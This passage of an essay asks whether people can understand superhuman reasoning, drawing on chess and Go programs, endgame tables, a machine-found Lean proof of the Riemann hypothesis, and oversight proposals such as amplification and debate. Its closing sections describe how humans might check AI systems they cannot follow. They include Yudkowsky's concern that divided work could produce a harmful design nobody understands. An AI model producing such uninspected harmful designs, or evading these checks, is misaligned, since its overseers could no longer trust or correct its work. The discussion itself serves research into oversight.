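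| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the proportion solved rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they learned to look for strange moves in general.

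One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square when Black attacked it with a pawn. The only difference was that Black's pawn had advanced one square. This weakened the shelter around Black's king, so White could profitably give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. Anyone who has followed this can say what would happen if part of the position were different, so they comprehend at least that position.

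The concept behind the puzzle is harder to define. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a different plan on the other side of the board, and Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet define. The experiment also tested only concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples, so it can't show whether AlphaZero has others that are too intricate to teach.

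### Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues graded 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs became available in 2017.

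The players' improvement went beyond memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game had reached a sequence that nobody had recorded before. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe a natural experiment in their review, *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

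The professionals must therefore have learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions, though it may not have been very alien. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined more than 118,000 human games from 1600 to 2024. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Programs trained without human games had largely arrived at openings that people already played. But Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, so it would miss new ideas later in a game.

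*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the question of tangled thoughts, because it measures how much the parts of a Go position depend on one another. The researchers added stones at random points on the board and recorded how KataGo's predictions changed for each group of stones and each contested area. They linked groups and areas whose predictions tended to change together, and summarised the strength of all the links in one number called tension, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Ten groups or areas joined in five separate pairs by links of strength 1 have a tension of 1, which rises to 9 if each is linked that strongly to all nine others.

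Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled at a higher level than before the rise. Modern professionals leave more connected fights unresolved at once, as the strongest programs do. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause, though earlier programs were also improving then. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners crowd their stones into local fights, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill.

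The programs still sustain slightly more tension than professionals, and human players make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining gap to human working memory. If they are right, better concepts have let people manage more interdependence than before but haven't removed the limit set by working memory.

### Move 37

In one online discussion of superintelligence, a participant suggested that how much people can understand of a larger mind's work depends on the domain. Superhuman chess is still chess, and people can follow most of it. In other domains, a larger mind might produce work that looks like noise to us. The participant was unsure whether AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was impossible to understand in terms that Go experts use, or belonged to a new style that people can absorb by rethinking the game.

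The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where players traditionally thought it would give the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Fan Hui, a professional player who worked with DeepMind, later looked at the program's records. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts his finding that AlphaGo had predicted it would play a different move and found this one only after Lee's previous stone. Fan thought no human would dare to play it because its value was too hard to estimate.

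His remark separates the idea behind the move from the judgement that it was the best move in that position. The idea is that influence over the centre can be worth more than players used to think, which people can learn and apply elsewhere. The judgement depended on AlphaGo's estimates for a large number of possible continuations. No principle about the centre can replace those estimates, because the same shoulder hit would be a mistake in many other positions.

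The record of Go since 2016 suggests that people can absorb much of the new style. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that newer models can explain their moves in English, which should make them easier to learn from. But a clear explanation may leave out the calculation that decided the move, so a player who finds it convincing may not understand why the move works.

### Endgame tables

Chess endgames provide clear examples of perfect play that people can't explain. Programmers build an endgame table by working backwards from every checkmate with a given set of pieces. They find all the positions from which one side can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and continue until there are no more. The finished table gives the result of every position and a best move.

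Tables now cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces, about 424 trillion. The longest forced win among them takes 549 moves. For hundreds of those moves a strong player can see no progress, and nobody knows a principle that would let a person find them. The chess writer Tim Krabbé judged that a grandmaster would play similar six-piece endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

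A fairly small program can generate the whole table from the rules of chess if it has enough time and storage. The table therefore has a short description, even though there is no shortcut for working it out. So the counting argument doesn't explain why people can't understand the longest wins, but irreducibility might.

Other endgame tables shrink very well. The table for a king and pawn against a king has fewer than 200,000 entries, excluding mirror images, and a textbook can replace it with a page or two of rules. For example, if White's pawn is in its own half, not on the edge of the board and safe from capture, White wins by getting the king to any of three squares two rows ahead of the pawn.

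Some endings lie in between. In 1977 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a computer that had a rook and used a table to defend perfectly. He could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to do it in the 50 that the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

The 549-move win may also have a principle that nobody has found yet, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that such principles always exist. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method that correctly determines the winner in chess on a board of n by n squares takes time that grows exponentially with some power of n. Concepts that people could always apply quickly would be a faster method, so no set of concepts can work that way for boards of every size. But the theorem doesn't rule out a principle for the ordinary board. J. M. Robson proved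 a similar result for Go under Japanese rules in 1983, and people have still learned a great deal about Go.

Participants in the same online discussion disagreed about what endgame tables imply for larger minds. One considered the tables inscrutable even in principle, because the best move depends on all the possible continuations and not on any smaller explanation. Another replied that the tables come from exhaustive search, not intelligence. This matters because if there is no smaller explanation, a superintelligence doesn't have one either. It could store the table and look up move 300, but it could explain why that move was best only by running through the alternatives. The tables would then be beyond every mind's comprehension, so they wouldn't be an example of a thought that a larger mind comprehends and people don't.

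The long wins may still follow regularities that involve thirty features of the position at once. A mind that could relate that many features might find these regularities obvious, while people would see only a list of moves.

### What makes a subject compressible

Chess has an endgame table that can be summarised on a page and others that nobody can summarise, so the domain alone doesn't decide whether better concepts will help. How much the answer depends on details matters more. In most positions with a king and pawn against a king, moving a distant king one square doesn't change the result, so a rule can ignore exactly where that king stands. In the longest wins, moving any piece one square may turn a win into a draw, so a rule that ignores any detail will often be wrong.

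If most parts of a larger mind's thought affect one another only slightly, a person can describe each part with a concept that leaves out the others, and correct the description where it fails. But if a small change in any part can reverse the conclusion, no concept can safely leave anything out.

Whether a concept is good enough also depends on how accurate the answer has to be. A Go professional who chooses slightly better moves on average will win more games, so a concept that is right most of the time is valuable. The four world champions still missed more than half of the new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, yet what they learned could help them in tournaments. But an engineer who has to guarantee that a design will never fail can't rely on a concept that is wrong in one case out of a hundred.

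A concept also has to apply often enough to be worth learning. Boolos's definition of a whole number replaces astronomically many nearly identical steps, and vectors are useful throughout physics. Someone could name one particular arrangement of a thousand facts, but they would have to learn all thousand before using the name and might never see the arrangement again.

How a machine reaches its conclusions gives some indication of whether there are concepts behind them. AlphaZero plays well in positions that were not in its training, and its network is far too small to store an answer for each one, so it must have found regularities that cover many positions. An endgame table needs no such regularities, because it has an entry for every position it covers. A learned system's success on new cases is therefore a good reason to look for concepts behind that success.

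Those concepts may still be too large for people. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied contains 16,384 numbers, and a regularity that combines several hundred of them could be easy for the network to use but far too large for a person to hold in mind. Their method favoured concepts that use few numbers, so the success with grandmasters is weak evidence about concepts that use many. A person could try to split such a regularity into smaller concepts, as Heaviside did with Maxwell's equations, but the evidence from games doesn't guarantee that the pieces would make sense separately.

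A mathematician who restates a proof using better concepts can check that the new version still proves the theorem, whereas a chess player who summarises AlphaZero's style can't be sure that the summary covers everything important. So people can shorten a long machine-found proof, such as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, without trusting that nothing essential was lost.

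## The machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Proofs too long for anyone to check by hand were controversial among mathematicians decades before machines could find such proofs themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest possible countries. They drew up a list of arrangements of countries, nearly 1,500 in the published version, and proved that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that any map containing it that needs five colours leads to a smaller map that also needs five, so the smallest map can't exist. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

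In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admired a genius called Simon so much that when he said a proof was too long to write down, they accepted the result and gave "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was similar in form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers. He also thought it brought an element of experiment into mathematics. The philosopher Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof.

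Tymoczko and Teller were arguing about verification. The four-colour proof is easier to comprehend than to verify. It is very long, but its plan fits into a paragraph, and its cases depend so little on one another that someone checking the 900th arrangement doesn't need to remember the 899th. However, it gives no reason why the list has to contain those particular arrangements. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues used only 633 arrangements, but they still needed a computer.

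The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups is long for a different reason. These groups are systems of symmetries that don't break down into smaller ones, much as primes don't factor, and the theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a psychiatrist's history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs. One case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages. The original proof takes up hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee read them all, so if anyone comprehends the whole proof, it is mathematicians as a group.

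Sometimes a proof is long only because no one has found a better one yet. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Few of his contemporaries accepted the argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, but he was paying for the printing himself and kept the text so terse that it was hard to follow. He published a longer version two years later.

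### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula estimates this number with an error of about 38,000. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that the error at a trillion can't be more than about 1.1 million, and it sets a corresponding limit for every larger number. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes and takes complex numbers, a + bi, as inputs. He proposed that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part, a, is exactly ½.

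The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made a proof public on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it also covers an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. He published no paper, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of code for the proof checker Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the files, and that nobody, Alpöge included, could explain the argument from end to end. Within a day, several independent programs had accepted the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified it.

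Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to publish. A few days later he called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages is not far short of the 100,000-page concept. Reading that many at a page an hour, eight hours a day, would take more than 20 years.

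About two hundred volunteers began to trim the code. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, which he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It came in a readable edition and a compact one. Published sizes vary, partly because some counts include every line and others leave out comments and blank lines. The figures below come from *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) and a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

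| Version | All lines | Lines of code only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million (Takamatsu and colleagues) or 17.5 million (Dehaye) | About 15 million |
| Trimmed by volunteers, 25 to 26 November | 14.6 million (Takamatsu and colleagues), later 13.7 million (Dehaye) | No separate count |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 478,000 | 300,000 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 113,000 | 76,000 |

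Counting only code, the compact edition is about 200 times shorter than the original. At a minute a line and eight hours a day, the original would take 86 years to read and the compact edition about five months. In five days, the proof went from longer than a person could read in a working life to about as long as a demanding university course. A minute a line may be far too fast for unfamiliar mathematics, but a slower pace would increase both reading times by the same factor.

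The proof's original size was a poor guide to how hard its ideas were. Fukui mentions that in September 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was more than 13 million lines long. Number theorists have understood why that theorem is true since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published the new part of the argument in two papers totaling about 130 pages. A formal proof is longer because it has to include the background that the papers take for granted and every step an expert would skip.

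Much of the Riemann proof was background too. Jay reports that, according to a volunteer project, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, or a little over a million lines. The rest built the tools for it, many of which were established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. In Letovsky's terms, a specialist's library already contains much of this mathematics.

### Used but not needed

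The volunteers hoped to shrink the proof by deleting results that nothing else used, but there were very few. Takamatsu and colleagues took a trimmed version of the proof and traced which results the five main theorems depended on, directly or indirectly. They found that removing everything else would have saved only 2.8% of the lines.

Nearly everything in the trimmed version had a use, but almost none of its text survives in the rewrite. Of the rewrite's 26,018 definitions and results, only 47 match one in the trimmed version by name and statement, and nine of those are statements that the rewriters had to keep. The average result is about 13.6 lines long in both versions, so the rewrite is smaller only because it has far fewer results. Takamatsu and colleagues compared only the text, so some of the old mathematics may survive in different words.

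Jay quotes Sernau's brief description of his method. Sernau expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications there, and then rewrote the result using new definitions. A toy example shows why this can work where deletion fails. Suppose one file defines f(x) as 2x + 6, a second defines g(y) as (y − 6)/2, and a third uses g(f(x)). Deleting either definition would break the third file. But expanding g(f(x)) gives ((2x + 6) − 6)/2, which simplifies to x, so neither definition is needed. Some sections also needed entirely new arguments.

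People would find it very hard to expand every definition on such a scale, because definitions help people by hiding their contents. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the rewrite, according to Jay, while Sernau and his colleagues provided direction and suggestions. The shorter proof therefore shows that the original was longer than necessary, but leaves open whether people could have found the shorter version without a machine.

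The rewrite also changed how the parts depend on one another. In the trimmed version, Takamatsu and colleagues found that all the top-level divisions of the code depended on each other, so a reader could not fully learn any one of them first. That is about as close as any real text has come to the 100,000-page concept. The rewrite has a general library that doesn't depend on the parts specific to this proof, so a reader can start there. The mutual dependence came at least partly from how Claude and Alpöge had arranged the material. It was also weaker between individual results than between divisions, because about half of the results in the trimmed version were used only within their own file, and a reader could forget them after finishing it.

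Nobody knows how much further the proof will shrink. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been building a rival short version, recorded that by the morning of 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition. It was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of results that the final theorem depended on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger idea. He may be right, but less than two days of small edits is too little evidence to tell how short the proof can get. The volunteers' trimming of the original had also been slow, and then the rewrite overtook it.

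Jay estimated that a written version of the compact edition would take fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming as many lines of code per page as in the 250,000-page version. But the 250,000 figure was a joke, and the same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310. That is almost certainly too few, since the longest guide so far has 265 pages and does not prove the hardest part.

### How much of the argument people can follow

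The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969, whose main trick is simple. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated zeros separately, so that (x − 3)² has two zeros at 3. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at every point of some set, the set can therefore have at most ten points. Stepanov constructed such polynomials to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems, which gave a new proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for those systems.

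Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier describes the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, as imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. The length of the chain grows with the square root of the range of numbers, so primes up to a trillion need about a million lifts. The hard part is understanding what each lift does and why the effects build up. The length of the chain doesn't necessarily make it hard to comprehend, since a long series of similar operations can be simple, like adding one a million times.

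Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three stages. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x never rise much above √x, at least in suitable ranges of x. The second shows that a zero with a real part greater than ½ would make these sums larger than that, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, by which every nontrivial zero with real part a has a counterpart with real part 1 − a, so no nontrivial zero has a real part less than ½ either.

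A reader of this outline can answer some what-if questions. For example, if the first stage had limited the sums only to about x to the power 0.6, the second would have ruled out real parts above 0.6 and the third those below 0.4. Zeros could then have had real parts anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the Riemann hypothesis would still be open. So people can comprehend how the stages fit together, but they can't yet explain why the first stage holds, and that stage contains nearly all the difficulty.

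Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide almost at once. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the second draft came out on 22 November, was written with three AI systems and covers only the zeta function. Its 265 pages derive the hypothesis from one main inequality, which corresponds to the first stage, and then reduce that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. The guide proves none of the thirteen outright. The gap is only in the explanation, because the Lean proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Thirteen precise statements are still much easier to work on than 17 million lines, because different people can take different ones.

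Shorter accounts followed. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists a 45-page outline of the rewritten proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, produced with Claude, that identifies the steps it takes on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on the rewrite and on Rubinstein's guide. It doesn't derive the central arithmetic bound, which is the part humans most need explained. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

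Takamatsu and colleagues counted at least 89 preprints about the proof in its first six days. None of this amounts to a complete account that people can read, but two weeks is a short time. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians took about three years to write out full versions, even though his papers were short and written for human readers.

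### The first proof and the right proof

Terence Tao treats this kind of comprehension as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results on the day of the release by how "digested" they were. All three came from Alpöge and various colleagues working with AI. The most digested was a proof that an idealised fluid without viscosity can develop a singularity, which came with a paper that people can read. Next was the corresponding result for fluids with viscosity, whose paper is technically readable and follows a route experts had expected, but still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

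All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking has little to do with certainty. It suggests that familiarity matters as much as size. Experts could see the strategy of the second proof because they had already considered it as a plan. But the Riemann proof seemed to Tao to draw on the full power of modern work in several advanced fields, and few people know all of them. He expected that digesting the proof would take some time, but thought that having a human author to talk to would help.

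In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao had argued in the summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. McBurnett recounts that Tao most values the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao expects proofs to become abundant, but journals and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce. AI can also help mathematicians digest proofs, but he calls its record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and hurries through the interesting ones.

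A complete and correct account could still leave readers puzzled about where its ideas came from, as the one-line proof about sums of two squares does. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, tries to avoid this by motivating each idea before he uses it. In his calculus series, he says he wants viewers to feel that they could have invented the subject themselves. An explanation of the Riemann proof in this style would have to make a chain of theta lifts seem natural to try. Sanderson also repeats a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest write definitions. Alpöge seems to agree about definitions, since McBurnett reports his view that real difficulty in a proof is a sign that mathematicians have set the problem up badly.

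Others are hopeful but expect a long wait. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it will take years to distil the ideas. Fukui reports that three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to write a proof that people can read.

The history of long proofs supports some optimism that people will eventually understand the Riemann proof, but it doesn't show when. Abel published a six-page proof 25 years after Ruffini's 500-page one, but the second version of the classification of the finite simple groups is still unfinished more than forty years after the classification was announced. The Riemann proof has already shrunk by more than Ruffini's did, but mathematicians cannot yet understand the result from the remaining 76,000 lines as they could from Abel's six pages.

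### Whether people have to understand a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that machine-checked code isn't enough for a proof, which people should also be able to understand and share. They think proofs are special because they give mathematicians reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since a reader can in principle check the whole argument alone. Formal proofs have long seemed the ideal because they leave nothing out, but De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine-written ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

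They are right that something is missing. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But the theorem is proved, and people can rely on it in further work without waiting for an explanation. If a proof had to be intelligible, whether an argument counted as a proof would also depend on its readers. The Riemann hypothesis would have been unproved in November and might become proved in some later year without any change to the argument. It seems simpler to say, as Teller does, that the proof exists and that people don't yet comprehend it.

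A proof that people can understand isn't necessarily correct either. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems within hours. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the argument into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's text was much easier for people to read than Alpöge's files, but reading it had not been enough to expose the flaw.

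Fukui calls the gap between what has been proved and what people understand an "understanding debt". On this view, mathematicians must provide the explanation because methods spread only through people who understand them, and nobody can apply a chain of theta lifts to the next problem without knowing why it works. This became less certain at the end of November, when Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, extended the method to further versions of the Riemann hypothesis within ten days. Its results still depend on three published theorems that it has not formalised. If AI systems did most of that work, a method can spread from one problem to another while people understand only its outline, and mathematicians would have to want the explanation for its own sake.

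### The proof and the search behind it

The case bears on larger minds only indirectly because the proof, like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, omits the search that found it. Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks, from early October to mid-November. In *Quanta Magazine*, as Torres reports, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this repeated, expert-guided work with the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge set out to carry Stepanov's idea over to the whole numbers, and Claude supplied much of the technical work in fields that Alpöge had not mastered. Alpöge could therefore follow and steer the search at the level of ideas without being able to follow all the details.

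The Lean files don't show how many lines of reasoning Claude pursued at the same time during the search. They don't determine the whole route to the conclusion either, since the rewrite proves the same theorems with entirely new arguments in some places. When mathematicians have a proof they can read, it may well resemble neither version. They could then explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing what led Claude to suggest a chain as long as the square root of the range.

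## Dividing and checking a thought that no one person can hold

Mathematicians may eventually simplify the Riemann proof enough for one person to comprehend it. If some thoughts can never be simplified that far, people can still divide them among themselves, or check a conclusion without comprehending the reasoning that led to it.

### Splitting a question among many people

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an extreme form of division. A person gets a hard question and a limited time to answer it, such as a day. They write smaller questions for helpers. Each helper sees only their own question and can divide it further among their own helpers. If everyone has three helpers and the questions pass down ten levels, 88,573 people contribute. Nobody has to relate more than one question and three answers, which is within the limit of about four items.

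The research organisation Ought studied this idea under the name factored cognition. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines it as breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time.

Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems to do work too hard for one person to judge. Nobody could hire 88,573 people for every question, so AI models would take the helpers' places. The researcher Beth Barnes described the process in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works with copies of that model as helpers, and a second model learns to imitate the whole team. This second model does the work of a tree two levels deep, and repeating the process adds more levels. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical forum post, explains that "amplification"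 means adding helpers and "distillation" means training a faster, automated version of the team.

The scheme suits a thought that can be split into parts, each with a short answer that helpers can use in working on the other parts. The 100,000-page concept has no such parts, so a helper given one page would have nothing useful to send back.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

In a written exchange in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky told Christiano that some thinking might not work when divided among people in this way. He called the scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Thousands of people would pass messages to one another, and nobody would know what the whole system was thinking about.

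Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He imagined helpers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, learn algebra by the evening and then stop. A helper might grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. But Yudkowsky doubted that any metaphor could explain the whole method well enough for someone to design with it, or that people who didn't know calculus would come up with such a metaphor. He expected the helpers to succeed only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be no safeguard, because they couldn't tell whether a design they didn't understand would do harm.

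Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with the replay argument, which shows that people can divide the work of any computation into small steps. He argues that the understanding may not be in any of those steps.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole. He planned to start with weak helpers that had no harmful aims, and to combine them only in ways that made them more capable without introducing such aims. He also agreed that a team of this kind could do no better than one person with unlimited time to think. But he thought even people working in short stints would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. He saw the disagreement as being about how far cognitive work can be broken up, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

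### Programmers in relay

Ought tried the idea with programmers who took turns at mathematical puzzles. Each had about ten minutes to continue from the code and notes that others had left.

One puzzle of this kind is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. For example, 41,063,625 is 345³, and two other arrangements of its digits are also cubes, 384³ and 405³. One programmer might notice that sorting the digits of each of these three cubes gives 01234566. Another could write code that sorts the digits of any cube, and a third could group the cubes whose sorted digits match. Each job can be understood without the others.

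One participant remembered a puzzle that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

The relay therefore worked well when someone found a part with a clear boundary. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because one programmer can understand the whole solution to such a puzzle. His example requires new concepts, and nobody knows whether people can invent those in ten-minute turns.

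### Convincing someone who cannot follow

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a machine outputs the claim that a thousand yes-or-no questions can be answered in a way that satisfies a long list of conditions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the machine can prove this by supplying the answers, and a person can then check the conditions one at a time. But there is no such obvious proof that no set of answers works, or that exactly a billion do.

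In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier who has little time and doesn't trust the prover. Computer scientists found in the 1980s that such a verifier can check many more claims by asking random questions.

A small example uses two facts, x and y, which are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 if at least one is yes and 0 otherwise, so its values in the four possible cases add up to 3. Suppose a dishonest prover says they add up to 4.

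1. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the combined total for y = 0 and y = 1. The true one is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To defend the total of 4, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1, whose values are 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and puts it in place of x. The prover's formula gives 15.
3. The verifier goes back to the original formula with x = 7. It gives 7 when y = 0 and 1 when y = 1, a total of 8. The prover has lied.

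A fact can't have the value 7, but the formula can still be calculated with that number. The method works because two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line gives the right value for at most one choice of x. If the verifier chooses at random from a million numbers, the prover has at most a one-in-a-million chance of getting away with the lie.

With twenty facts there are 1,048,576 cases, but the conversation takes only twenty rounds. In each round the verifier replaces one more fact with a random number, and a prover who has lied once almost always has to lie again. The last claim is about a single value, which the verifier can calculate. If each round involves a straight line, the chance that a lying prover goes undetected through all twenty rounds is at most about 1 in 50,000. The verifier needs a short formula for the rule, so the method is little help with the patternless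 rules that Shannon counted.

At the end, the verifier can be almost certain that the total is right without having any idea why.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that two classes of yes-or-no questions, IP and PSPACE, are identical. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can convince a verifier through such a conversation, when the verifier's working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

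For example, PSPACE includes the question of who wins a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. A computer can go through every line of play, reusing the same memory each time, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Shamir's theorem shows that a prover with unlimited computing power could convince a verifier of the answer in a conversation of manageable length.

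### Debate before a human judge

The verifier in the example could put 7 into a formula, but nobody can do that with a person's opinion about whether a piece of software is safe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using an opponent instead. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

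Suppose one debater says that White can force a win in a game that lasts forty turns. That debater names a move for White, the other names a reply for Black, and they continue until the game ends. If White can force a win, the first debater always has a move that preserves it; otherwise, the second always has a reply that prevents it. With thirty possible moves at each turn, there are about 10⁵⁹ lines of play, but the judge only has to look at the final position of the one the debaters played.

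Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters, but can settle only questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check directly when hearing one side. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When competing agents chose the pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

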